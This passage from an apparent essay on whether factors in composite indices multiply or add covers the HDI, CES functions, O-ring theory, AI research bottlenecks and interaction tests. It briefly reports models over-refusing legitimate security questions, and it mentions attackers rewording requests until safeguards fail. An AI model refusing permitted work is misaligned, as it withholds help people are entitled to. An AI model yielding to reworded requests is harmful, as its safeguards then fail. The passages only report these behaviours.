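a × dA ÷ A + b × dG ÷ G = 0

and therefore

dG = −(a ÷ b) × (G ÷ A) × dA

Here dA and dG are the small changes in capability and governance. The exponents alone fix the trade-off in percentages, but the trade-off in points also depends on where a country starts. With equal exponents, a country with a capability of 0.9 and governance of 0.2 can lose 0.22 points of governance for each point of capability it gains and keep the same score. A country with a capability of 0.2 and governance of 0.9 can lose 4.5 points. The second rate is about 20 times the first, whereas a weighted sum would give both countries the same rate.

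The same calculation applies to the safety dashboard. At w = 0.5, one extra point of capability changes model P's score as much as 1.4 points of safety would, but changes model Q's score only as much as 0.33 points would. A user who moves the slider to the middle accepts both trade-offs, probably without knowing it.

The economist Martin Ravallion argued that publishers of composite indices should state such trade-offs openly. His main example was the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme uses to rank countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2009 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled components. In 2010 the programme switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

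The 2010 index measured life expectancy from a zero point of 20 years. For income it used a logarithm with a zero point of $163 a year, the lowest figure in its data. With natural logarithms, the extra income that has the same effect on the HDI as one more year of life expectancy is

income × log(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

The last column below shows what the result would be with an arithmetic mean of the same components.

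| | Income per person | Life expectancy | One year of life, geometric mean | One year of life, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2010 | $176 | 47 | $0.50 | $18 |
| A rich country | $80,000 | 76 | $8,850 | $8,200 |

Zimbabwe's income was so close to the zero point that another $14 per person would have doubled its income component. Life expectancy would have had to rise from 47 to 74 to produce the same gain in the HDI. Ravallion objected that few users would realise this, and that a poor country with a collapsing health service could see its HDI rise because of slight economic growth.

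Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, defended the new formula. They replied that the HDI measures people's capabilities and is not a function for governments to maximise, so its trade-offs are not prices for human life. In their view, the index gives a year of life a low dollar value in poor countries because each dollar adds much more to people's capabilities there.

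That reply explains only part of the gap in the table. Taking the logarithm of income already makes a dollar count for more in a poor country, which is why even the arithmetic mean gives $18 and $8,200. The further fall from $18 to 50 cents comes from multiplying the components, because the income component reaches zero just below Zimbabwe's income. Ravallion pointed to an alternative that raises each component to a power and then adds the results. With square roots, Zimbabwe's figure would be about $3. Even if nobody should treat the HDI as a set of prices, publishing the trade-offs would help readers decide whether to accept the ranking.

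### From averages to weakest links

The arithmetic and geometric means are two of many possible rules. The harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/G), is stricter about weaknesses, and the minimum counts only the worse factor. Here are the scores for a country with a capability of 0.9 and governance of 0.2, and what happens when either factor improves by 0.1:

| Rule | Score | Score if governance rises to 0.3 | Score if capability rises to 1.0 | Elasticity of substitution |
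|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Infinite |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

A country with 0.5 on both factors scores 0.5 under every rule. It therefore ranks below the first country under the arithmetic mean and above it under the other three rules.

Economists treat all four as cases of one formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

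Y = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ) × G^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight θ is 0.5 in the table, and ρ sets how well one factor can replace the other. The arithmetic mean has ρ = 1 and the harmonic mean has ρ = −1. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, with exponents θ and 1 − θ, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum of the two factors. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If one input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the other, a cost-minimising firm will use about σ per cent less of it relative to the other.

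The exponents therefore give each factor's importance, while σ determines how far one factor can compensate for another. Multiplying the factors fixes σ at 1, however carefully the exponents are estimated. The requirement that zero governance give a score of zero does not establish that the factors multiply, because every rule in this family with σ of 1 or less meets it.

The choice of rule hardly matters for countries with similar capability and governance scores. With factors of 0.55 and 0.45, the first three rules give 0.500, 0.497 and 0.495. Since capability and governance tend to rise together, a set of real countries may include few whose two scores differ enough to distinguish the rules.

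Emmerson and colleagues give users a similar choice of summary for the safety tests themselves. The average score uses a model's responses under several wordings and settings, while the worst-case score takes the lowest result for each item and then averages across items. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, small models from Meta and Google, both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50 respectively. The average suits questions about typical use, while the worst case better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep rewording a request until it works.

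### Kremer's O-ring theory

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known argument for multiplying in 1993. He named his theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, making a product takes n tasks, and a worker's quality q is the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of an error that ruins everything. Leaving out capital, expected output is

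output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per task if nobody makes a mistake. If ten workers each have a quality of 0.95, 60 per cent of the value survives. If each has 0.99, 90 per cent survives, so a 4 per cent improvement in every worker raises output by half.

Kremer used a multiplicative form to explain why skilled workers cluster in the same firms and countries. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9, two have a quality of 0.5, and each firm needs two workers. Pairing workers of equal quality gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Small differences in skill can then accompany large differences in wages.

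The argument for multiplying assumes that an error at one step spoils the work done at the others, and that extra quantity cannot make up for poor quality. Both assumptions can be checked against how production works. When q is a probability, the model is also a probability chain. Inspection can weaken the case for multiplying the original q values. If checks after each task catch 80 per cent of errors in time, a quality of 0.95 becomes 0.99, and ten workers at 0.95 do as well as ten unchecked workers at 0.99.

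For AI and governance, the theory would support multiplying the two where bad governance ruins whatever AI capability produces, as when a court throws out every decision that an unlawful system has made. It gives less support where the two contribute separately, as when a translation app remains useful to people whose government is corrupt. Kremer's formula also needs the share of value that survives, which a governance index does not measure, so using an index there requires evidence of how governance at each score affects output.

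### When capability brings both benefit and harm

Country indices usually count capability as an advantage, while the safety dashboard counts it against a model. Both can be right, because a system that helps a chemist design medicines may also help someone design poisons. A single product can't represent both effects, because the sign of capability's exponent determines whether more capability always raises the result or always lowers it.

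Suppose the benefit of AI is A × G and the harm is A² × (1 − G), in the same units, where A is capability and G is governance. With governance of 0.8, raising capability from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the net benefit from 0.15 to 0.51. With governance of 0.3, the same rise turns a net benefit of 0.03 into a net loss of 0.21. The net benefit is a difference between two products, not itself a product, and taking logarithms doesn't help because a net loss has no logarithm.

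It is safer to estimate benefit and harm in separate equations and publish both. Decision-makers can then see how the total depends on how they value each. Even a pure safety score needs some safeguard against rewarding models for being less useful. Emmerson and colleagues measure how often models refuse legitimate security questions. They leave this rate out of the risk score because it doesn't measure risk, but they report it beside the score because a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber attacks.

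### Computing power and research labour

Whether AI could speed up its own development depends heavily on σ. AI research needs both cognitive labour and compute for experiments. If AI systems take over the labour, it could become abundant while compute stays fixed. Research could still keep accelerating if σ is above 1, because labour can replace compute, but if σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits how much research output can grow. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equal with equal weights, even unlimited labour can at most double research output.

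In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made the first empirical estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at leading AI companies. They fitted two versions of the CES function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero, so they are strong complements. The first result would permit an "intelligence explosion" from better software alone, while the second suggests that one would need more chips.

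An invented case shows how the same records can support both. A company that minimises costs will choose

compute ÷ labour = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Suppose wages double while the price of a computation falls to a quarter, so labour becomes 8 times as expensive relative to compute. The company responds by using 64 times as much compute per researcher. Since 8² = 64, σ is 2. But suppose a useful experiment also needs 64 times as much compute as before. An experiment then costs 16 times as much, while wages have only doubled. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher, so σ is zero when measured in experiments.

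The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a method that works on a small model reliably works on a large one, the baseline version is closer to the truth. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of some methods grows with compute, which is a reason for doubt, since a small test could miss such an advantage. But σ would be near zero only if every useful experiment had to be at the frontier, and their finding doesn't show that. Whitfill and Wu stress how limited their data on research compute and wages are, and plan randomised trials to measure σ more directly.

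Two theoretical papers from the autumn of 2026 cite their work as a reason to take the experimental compute bottleneck seriously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental compute among several inputs that could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research, along with human labour and compute for training and running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this bottleneck out and analyses only the question of when AI thinking can replace human thinking.

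*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes its functional form. It treats research as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, between 0 and 1, so the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. Two exponents, η and μ, describe the effects of better technology. A 1 per cent improvement raises the research that AI does per unit of compute by η per cent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ per cent. If μ is 0.5, a fourfold improvement halves that share. The model can show what follows from given values of σ, η and μ, but it can't be evidence that tasks are complements, because it assumes they are.

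### Coding activity and software releases

Software development provides more direct evidence because researchers can observe several stages of the same process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their use of AI tools. They matched developers who adopted the tools with similar developers and compared their activity before and after adoption. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

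Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180 per cent, but projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. They attribute the smaller gains later in the process to weak links, meaning steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. They also found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four large app marketplaces, while total usage did not rise.

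These figures count against a simple product with exponents of 1, in which 180 per cent more coding would mean 180 per cent more releases if the other steps stayed the same. But the fall from 180 to 30 per cent doesn't by itself require σ to be below 1. Treating coding activity as one input, a weighted product with an exponent of 0.255 on it also gives a 30 per cent rise, because 2.8^0.255 = 1.30. So does a CES function with σ = 0.25 and a weight of 0.57 on coding. The two would come apart at other levels of coding:

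| Rise in coding activity | Rise in releases, weighted product | Rise in releases, CES with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 16% |
| 180% | 30% | 30% |
| 400% | 51% | 32% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 33% |

If σ is 0.25, the next generation of coding tools will add almost nothing to the number of releases unless people also get faster at reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Under the weighted product, each further gain in coding would still increase releases. Release counts after each generation of tools would therefore be better evidence about which functional form is right than the total for the latest generation alone.

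Commit counts may also overstate how much extra work developers did. An autonomous agent might commit smaller changes more often than a person would, and some of the extra code may be for experiments nobody intended to release. That would make the gap between coding and releases look larger than it is, and σ look smaller. Marketplace usage may also have stayed flat because people have limited time for apps, however many developers produce. The study is still strong evidence that a large gain on one task need not produce a similar gain in final output, which is a problem for any estimate that multiplies a saving per task by the share of tasks affected.

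## Statistical tests of whether factors multiply

Taking logarithms removes the interaction in a product, so finding an interaction in raw data and finding none in logged data may both be evidence for the same product. The tests below are for causal product models, not for scoring rules or probability chains.

### One test for each scale

On the original scale, analysts fit the regression

Y = b₀ + b₁ × A + b₂ × G + b₃ × (A × G)

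and check whether b₃ differs from zero. It is zero if the effects of capability and governance simply add. If the two multiply with exponents of 1, b₃ equals the constant k.

On the logarithmic scale, the regression is

log Y = c₀ + a × log A + b × log G + d × (log A × log G)

In a pure product, d is zero whatever the exponents, because each factor's elasticity is constant. If d isn't zero, the elasticity of one factor changes with the level of the other.

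Here are the outcomes under three rules when each factor can be 2 or 4:

| Rule | Both factors 2 | One factor 2, the other 4 | Both factors 4 | Interaction in raw units | Interaction in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | None | Negative |
| Product | 4 | 8 | 16 | Positive | None |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 4 | Positive | Positive |

Raising capability from 2 to 4 doubles the outcome under the product rule, whether governance is 2 or 4. Under the sum rule, it adds 2 to the outcome, a rise of 50 per cent when governance is 2 and 33 per cent when governance is 4.

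A positive b₃ is evidence against a sum, but it fits a weakest-link rule as well as a product. Only the logged regression can distinguish those two. In that regression, d is approximately θ × (1 − θ) × (1 − σ) ÷ σ for a CES function with σ close to 1, where θ is the weight on capability. With equal weights and a σ of 0.8, d is only about 0.06, so an analyst needs a precise estimate to detect the difference from a product. An estimate of 0.02 with an interval from −0.5 to 0.54 is near zero but doesn't support any particular rule, because it would also fit a sum.

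### Why a high correlation proves little

Many analysts only compute the product of the factors and report that it correlates highly with the outcome. This result supports an additive model as well as a multiplicative one, because if both factors raise the outcome, their sum and product usually correlate strongly with each other.

Checking which of the two correlates better is not safe either. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed two sets of data, free of random error, in which the wrong model wins. In one, a clinician rates patients' neuroticism from two test scores, with eight and three levels. The ratings follow the formula

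Y = 30 + (X₁ − 6) × (4 − X₂)

exactly, so the effects multiply. Yet a weighted sum of the test scores correlates at 0.930 with the ratings, while a product of powers, fitted with logarithms, manages only 0.899. The product does worse because the fitting method assumes that the zero points of the test scores are the true ones, and in this formula the true zeros are at 6 and 4.

The other set describes how attractive people find various jobs. Each of two cues has the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and attractiveness rises by one point whenever either cue doubles. The effects add, but the product correlates at 0.998 and the weighted sum at only 0.933, because fitting the product involves taking logarithms, which happens to make the cues' effects linear.

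Psychologists had been choosing between models by comparing correlations. Birnbaum mentions a study in which the product correlated better for 32 of 37 people who ranked jobs, and another in which the sum correlated better for all 29 clinicians. Comparing correlations could not establish either study's conclusion, though Birnbaum's examples don't prove that either conclusion was wrong.

Birnbaum recommends plotting the outcome against one factor, with a separate line for each level of the other. Parallel lines mean the effects add, even if the lines are curved. Straight lines that meet at a single point mean the effects multiply, with the true zero where they meet. The plot needs outcomes for most combinations of the two factors. An experimenter can arrange that, but a list of countries may include none with high capability and poor governance.

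### What a shifted zero does to each test

Moving the zero point of an index can reverse a ranking by products, as when an institute adds 5 to every governance score, but it doesn't affect the test of b₃. Suppose the institute publishes H = G + 5. Then

k × A × G = k × A × (H − 5) = k × (A × H) − 5k × A

The coefficient on the product is still k, and only the coefficient on capability has changed, from zero to −5k. The improvement in fit from adding the product stays the same. Arnold and Evans made this argument in *Testing multiplicative models does not require ratio scales* (1979), and Busemeyer and Jones give the algebra for shifts in all three variables. The regression has to include capability and governance as separate terms, because those terms absorb the shift.

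For the same reason, b₁ and b₂ don't measure separate effects of capability and governance in any absolute sense. Another choice of zeros would change them, and might change their signs. Without knowing the true zeros, an analyst can test whether there is a multiplicative component but not whether the product is the whole story. (That is why Greenwald and colleagues had to defend their zero points before they could claim a pure product.)

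The logged regression is less robust. Adding 10 to every outcome in the product row of the table above changes the outcomes to 14, 18 and 26. Raising capability now increases the outcome by 29 per cent when governance is 2 and by 44 per cent when it is 4, so d is positive even though the factors multiply. A shifted zero on one of the factors matters less because it only bends the relationship with that factor, but a bend can also be mistaken for an interaction, as shown below.

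The logged test therefore suits outcomes with a true zero, such as income, emissions or deaths. For an outcome that is itself an index, usually only the raw test is available. The logged test also can't include outcomes of exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. Dropping those cases discards some of the best evidence about a multiplicative model, which predicts a zero outcome when any factor is zero.

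### Products that look like sums

Over a narrow range of values, a product is hard to distinguish from a sum. Suppose the two factors are independent, and each has a standard deviation of v times its mean. The share of the product's variance that no weighted sum can reproduce is

v² ÷ (2 + v²)

For factors with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, v is 0.2 and the share is 2 per cent. With a standard deviation of 20, the share is 7 per cent. So even when an outcome is exactly a product, adding A × G to the regression may improve the fit only slightly, and a small improvement isn't evidence that the effects add.

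Measurement error makes this small signal smaller. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. Busemeyer and Jones show that if two factors are uncorrelated and each is measured as a deviation from its mean, the reliability of their product is the product of their reliabilities. Two indices with respectable reliabilities of 0.8 give a product with a reliability of 0.64, and three give 0.51. The improvement in fit shrinks in the same proportion, so with two such indices the 7 per cent above would become less than 5. Collecting more cases doesn't correct this, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. Analysts who know the reliabilities from elsewhere can adjust for them, though the usual formulas assume that the errors in the two measures are unrelated.

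Psychologists long wondered why laboratory experiments often found interactions while field studies rarely did. In *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects* (1993), McClelland and Judd simulated 100 studies of each kind. Every study had 100 observations, the same true interaction, the same amount of noise and no measurement error. In the experiments, both factors took only their extreme values of −1 and 1, with a quarter of the observations at each combination. In the field studies, the factors followed a bell curve between those limits. The experiments detected the interaction 74 per cent of the time and the field studies 9 per cent. A field study would have needed about 1,900 observations to match the precision of an experiment with 100.

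Cases in which both factors are far from average provide most of the information about whether the factors multiply. When governance is average, it neither strengthens nor weakens the effect of capability, however high capability is. In a bell-shaped distribution, few cases are far from average on both factors.

McClelland and Judd also analysed a survey of 1,646 adolescents that counted their problem behaviours, the risks they faced and possible protective factors, with protection scored from 0 to 7. For adolescents with no protection, each additional risk was associated with 8.7 more points of problem behaviour. Each additional point of protection reduced this by 1.23, so risks made almost no difference at the highest level. The interaction was as strong as it could be without implying that risks reduce problem behaviour in well-protected adolescents, but it accounted for only 1 per cent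 of the remaining variation. A sample of 65 adolescents would have estimated the interaction just as precisely if a quarter of them had been at each extreme combination of risk and protection.

Analysts who compare countries can't assign extreme values or find another thousand countries, but they may be able to study smaller units, such as firms or hospitals, and oversample those with unusual combinations of factor values. Oversampling makes the interaction easier to detect but exaggerates how much of the variation it explains in the whole population. The sample also needs some cases with intermediate values, because two values of each factor aren't enough to check for curvature.

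### Curvature that looks like an interaction

When two factors rise and fall together, A × G is nearly the same variable as A² or G². If the effect of capability accelerates as capability rises and the analyst has left out the squared terms, the product term will capture the acceleration, and the regression will show a positive interaction that may not exist.

It can even give an existing interaction the wrong sign. Ganzach (1997), in *Misleading Interaction and Curvilinear Terms*, simulated data from

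Y = X + Z + X² + Z² − X × Z + noise

with a correlation of 0.7 between X and Z. The true interaction is negative, so each factor matters less when the other is high. In all 500 simulations, each with 1,000 cases, a regression without the squared terms found a significant positive interaction. Large samples are no protection here, and make the wrong answer look more certain.

Ganzach found the same reversal in a survey of 7,748 young Americans. He expected the better-educated parent to have more influence on how many years of schooling a child planned to complete, so that one parent's education could partly substitute for the other's, which implies a negative interaction. The regression without squared terms appeared to contradict him, with a coefficient of 0.017 on the product of the parents' education, but adding the squared terms changed the coefficient to −0.012. The parents' years of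 schooling had a correlation of 0.67, and each parent's education mattered more above 12 years than below.

In the logged regression, the corresponding precaution is to add (log A)² and (log G)². This matters for the countries that York, Rosa and Dietz studied, where the elasticity of emissions changed with income. If richer countries have better technology, a nonlinear effect of income could easily be mistaken for an interaction between income and technology.

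With a correlation of 0.9 between the logged factors, including the extra terms will widen the interval around d, because the data contain little information about whether elasticities change with the factor itself or with the other one. Without those terms, correlation between the factors makes interactions somewhat easier to detect, since it produces more cases that are extreme on both, as McClelland and Judd's examples show. That advantage is useful only to someone who already knows that there is no curvature.

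### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Logarithms remove the interaction in a product because they compress high values more than low ones. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus warned in 1978 that many interactions can be removed this way. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use his example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14. The same increase in speed therefore saves different amounts of time, and speed and time are both valid scales.

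An interaction is safe from such changes only if the effect of one factor reverses direction, as in the earlier example where capability helps well-governed countries and harms badly governed ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues found only four interactions of this kind among the 66 significant interactions between two factors, each with two levels, in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. They also gave invented results to 100 psychology students and academics, and only four recognised that one of the interactions depended on the scale.

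The choice of scale can change the sign of an interaction as well as its size. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) illustrate this with an invented example in which a company's mentoring scheme reduces the share of staff who resign from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site staff. The reduction is larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 compared with 3.4), but larger for remote staff as a proportion of the original risk (76 per cent compared with 30 per cent).

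Rohrer and Arslan argue that the decision should determine the scale. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should compare effects in percentage points, and therefore mentor the on-site staff. The same reasoning applies to a causal product. If a health ministry wants to save lives, an interaction in the number of lives saved is real and useful, even though taking logarithms would remove it.

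The objection is much stronger when the outcome is an index of something nobody can measure directly, such as "national benefit from AI". When all the factors are positive, raising one always raises their product, whatever the values of the others, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the index could just as well be replaced by its logarithm, "the factors multiply" and "the factors add" are two descriptions of the same data.

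An index with an upper limit can also create a false interaction. Suppose better governance adds 20 points to every country's benefit, but the scale stops at 100. A country that starts at 90 appears to gain only 10, so a regression will show that governance helps less where capability is high. Rohrer and Arslan recommend a model that treats a score at the limit as "this much or more", which removes the false interaction in their simulated data.

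### Tests that need only an order

Some tests need only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, not a measurement scale. They come from conjoint measurement, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. If the contributions of two factors add on some scale, the ranking must meet the theory's cancellation conditions. The ranking must also meet them if the factors are positive and multiply, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

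The simplest condition, independence, requires that if high capability gives a better outcome than low capability at one level of governance, it does so at every level. The earlier example in which AI brings both benefit and harm violates this condition, so no product of positive factors could fit it.

Double cancellation needs three levels of each factor. Here is a ranking of nine countries, with 9 as the best outcome:

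| | Poor governance | Fair governance | Good governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium capability | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| High capability | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Every improvement in either factor improves the outcome, so the ranking passes the independence test. Low capability with fair governance (3) beats medium capability with poor governance (2), so going from poor to fair governance is worth more than going from low to medium capability. Medium capability with good governance (8) beats high capability with fair governance (7), so going from fair to good governance is worth more than going from medium to high capability. Both governance steps together should then be worth more than both capability steps, and low capability with good governance (4) should beat high capability with poor governance (5). It doesn't, so neither a sum nor a product can produce this table.

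A ranking that passes both checks is equally consistent with a product and a sum. In real data, a pair of countries may also be in the wrong order by chance, for example because one had a bad year, so analysts need several countries in each cell or a count of how often the condition fails. Busemeyer and Jones add that the informative combinations may be very rare in observational data.

If the factors multiply, it also follows that no case with a factor near zero can have a high outcome. Checking this requires a factor with a true zero, and the check is weaker when the exponent is small. For example, if a hospital's electricity supply is 5 per cent of the level in the best hospitals and the exponent is 1, its benefit from diagnostic software can be at most 5 per cent of what a hospital with the same software and the best supply would get. With an exponent of 0.2, it could still be 55 per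 cent, which would not look unusual.

One well-measured hospital with almost no electricity but excellent results from the software would be strong evidence against a multiplicative model with an exponent of 1. Finding no such hospital would be weaker evidence for the model, because a weakest-link rule makes the same prediction and the data may include hardly any hospitals with so little electricity.

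### Ability times motivation

The idea that job performance equals ability multiplied by motivation illustrates how these problems combine. In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom wrote that the two had an interactive rather than additive effect on performance, and textbooks have repeated the formula ever since. The formula is appealing because even a brilliant employee achieves nothing without effort.

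Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, went through more than 3,000 studies and found 57 that appeared to meet their criteria. None included the statistics needed to test the product of ability and motivation, so the team wrote to the researchers, 33 of whom sent data or ran the analysis. This gave 40 samples with 8,507 people for the interaction test. Ability scores came from objective tests, and motivation scores from measures of effort, goals or general drive to achieve. These scores have no true zero, so the raw-scale test was the appropriate one.

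Adding the product to a regression on ability and motivation raised the multiple correlation with performance from 0.56 to 0.58, after corrections for measurement error and for the limited range of people in the samples. Of the variance that the model explained, ability accounted for 60.1 per cent, motivation for 30.5 and the interaction for 9.4. The effect of ability, in standard deviations of performance, hardly changed with motivation:

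| Setting | Effect of ability when motivation is low | Average | High | Interaction's share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 9.4% |
| Jobs | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 17.0% |
| Training | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 10.3% |
| Laboratory | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2.3% |

(Low and high mean one standard deviation below and above the average.)

Even the 9.4 per cent is probably too high, because a share can't be negative and so chance patterns in small samples push the average up. The interaction's share was 12.2 per cent in published studies and 2.0 per cent in unpublished ones, and it tended to be larger in smaller samples. Van Iddekinge and colleagues concluded that the effects of ability and motivation are additive.

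They also report that the effect of ability rose noticeably with motivation in 23 of 67 analyses, fell noticeably in 17 and barely changed in 27. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because in a sample of about 200 people, which is typical here, chance alone would produce a "noticeable" change roughly 40% of the time.

In 2021 Jeffrey Vancouver and three colleagues objected to judging whether factors multiply by how much adding their product improves the fit. They simulated 1,000 people whose performance was exactly ability times motivation, where each factor had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of ability and motivation still explained 98 per cent of the variance in performance, so they argued that a small improvement from adding the product can't show that the effects add.

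Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, replied that the interaction in the simulated data really was small and that the regression had detected it correctly. In their view, the critics should have simulated only the part of the product that is unrelated to either factor. They also applied the critics' preferred test, which checks only whether the product term is statistically significant, to 69 datasets. The term was significant in seven, and in two of those the effect of ability fell as motivation rose.

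The critics have the stronger argument about the simulation. Someone who claims that performance is ability times motivation means the whole product, which naturally correlates with both factors. In what Van Iddekinge and colleagues call a pure multiplying model, ability harms performance whenever motivation is below average, but Vroom's formula doesn't imply that.

Seven significant results out of 69 are also weak evidence against a product. According to the reply, a sample of 159 is enough to detect an interaction that explains an extra 5 per cent of the variance in performance, and the samples averaged 215. But ability and motivation together explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in the typical study. If performance were an exact product plus noise, with the critics' values, the interaction would explain about 0.2 per cent, and a study of 215 people would detect it roughly one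 time in ten, which is about the rate found.

The effects in the table are better evidence. With the critics' values, a multiplicative model predicts that the effect of ability is 20 per cent below average when motivation is low and 20 per cent above average when it is high. For all samples together, the predicted effects are 0.19 and 0.29. The observed effects, 0.22 and 0.25, are closer together, but the predictions are within their 95 per cent intervals. For the laboratory samples, the predictions are 0.27 and 0.41, both just outside the intervals around the observed 0.34. The laboratory samples are therefore the strongest evidence that the effects add, at least if motivation varied as much there as in the critics' simulation.

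Both sides accept that a person with no motivation would achieve nothing. Van Iddekinge and colleagues reply that real organisations don't have such people, because they quit or get dismissed. An employer choosing among ordinary applicants can therefore add the scores for ability and motivation, and let strong motivation make up for somewhat lower ability. But the 40 samples contain little information about people who make almost no effort, for whom a sum and a product differ most.

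## A worked audit: AI opportunity times governance in 144 countries

The Effective Cognitive Population (ECP) multiplies a country's AI opportunity by its governance. Shin introduced the measure in a single-author preprint in August 2026, before peer review, and published tests of the multiplication with it. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check the calculations.

### The formula and its ingredients

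The formula is

ECP = N × H × (1 + A × C)

where N is population, H is human capital per person, A is AI opportunity and C is "conversion governance", the rules and institutions that help a country put AI to use.

H comes from the World Bank's *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026), which estimates how much health, education and work experience a child born today can expect to accumulate. Scores run from 0 to 325, and 10 more points mean roughly 10 per cent higher lifetime earnings, so the score is a logarithm. Shin therefore exponentiates it before multiplying:

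H = exp((score − 325) ÷ 100)

In 2025 Japan scored 284 and Chad 89, which gives Japan 7 times as much human capital per person. Multiplying population by the raw scores would have made the ratio only 3.2.

A and C come from the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* for 2023, which has four parts. A is the average of two of them, "digital infrastructure" and "innovation and economic integration", and C is a third, "regulation and ethics". Shin leaves out the fourth, human capital and labour market policies, because H already covers education and employment and including it would count them twice. Adding the fourth part to the governance term changes the errors reported below by less than 1 per cent.

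These factors measure less than their names suggest. Digital infrastructure includes telephone lines and the reliability of the post. Regulation and ethics mostly measures the general quality of government, because it combines a survey question about how well the legal framework adapts to digital business with ratings of government effectiveness and of "voice and accountability". It has no indicator for laws on AI. Only one indicator in A, on research and patents in new technologies, is directly about AI, and none measures how much people use it. The IMF also advises against using the index for rankings, since several indicators record people's perceptions.

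Take an invented country with 10 million people and a human capital score of 200. Its H is exp(−1.25), or 0.287. If it scores 0.6 on digital infrastructure and 0.4 on innovation and integration, A is 0.5. With governance of 0.6, A × C is 0.3, and

ECP = 10 million × 0.287 × 1.3 = 3.7 million

H describes the prospects of today's newborns, not the skills of today's workers, so the result doesn't mean that the country has 3.7 million fully productive people. Shin warns against reading it as a headcount.

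Because of the 1 in the bracket, the ECP is not a pure product of all its factors. If governance fell to zero, this country would lose only its AI bonus and keep an ECP of 2.9 million. Raising governance by 10 per cent, from 0.6 to 0.66, increases the ECP by 2.3 per cent, whereas raising H by 10 per cent increases it by 10 per cent.

A and C are at most 1, so the bracket can at most double a country's capacity. Shin calls this limit a normalisation, not an estimate of what AI will do. He also tries weaker versions that multiply A × C by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

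### The fit to output in 2024

Shin compared several measures of national capacity with GDP in 2024, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. For each measure he fitted the regression

log output = constant + b × log measure

R-squared is the share of the variation in log output that the regression explains. The held-out error comes from leave-one-out testing, in which the analyst fits the regression to 143 countries, predicts the output of the one left out and records the error, then repeats this for every country. The held-out error is the square root of the average squared error. The last column below converts it from logarithms into a ratio.

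| Measure | R-squared | Held-out error | Typical error as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (N) | 0.623 | 1.142 | 3.1 times too high or too low |
| Population and human capital (N × H) | 0.849 | 0.723 | 2.1 times |
| ECP | 0.882 | 0.641 | 1.9 times |

Counting only people of working age gives a similar reduction in error, from 0.664 without the AI term to 0.582 with it. Shin also drew 20,000 random samples from the 144 countries. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction was 0.068 to 0.097, so the improvement does not depend on a handful of countries.

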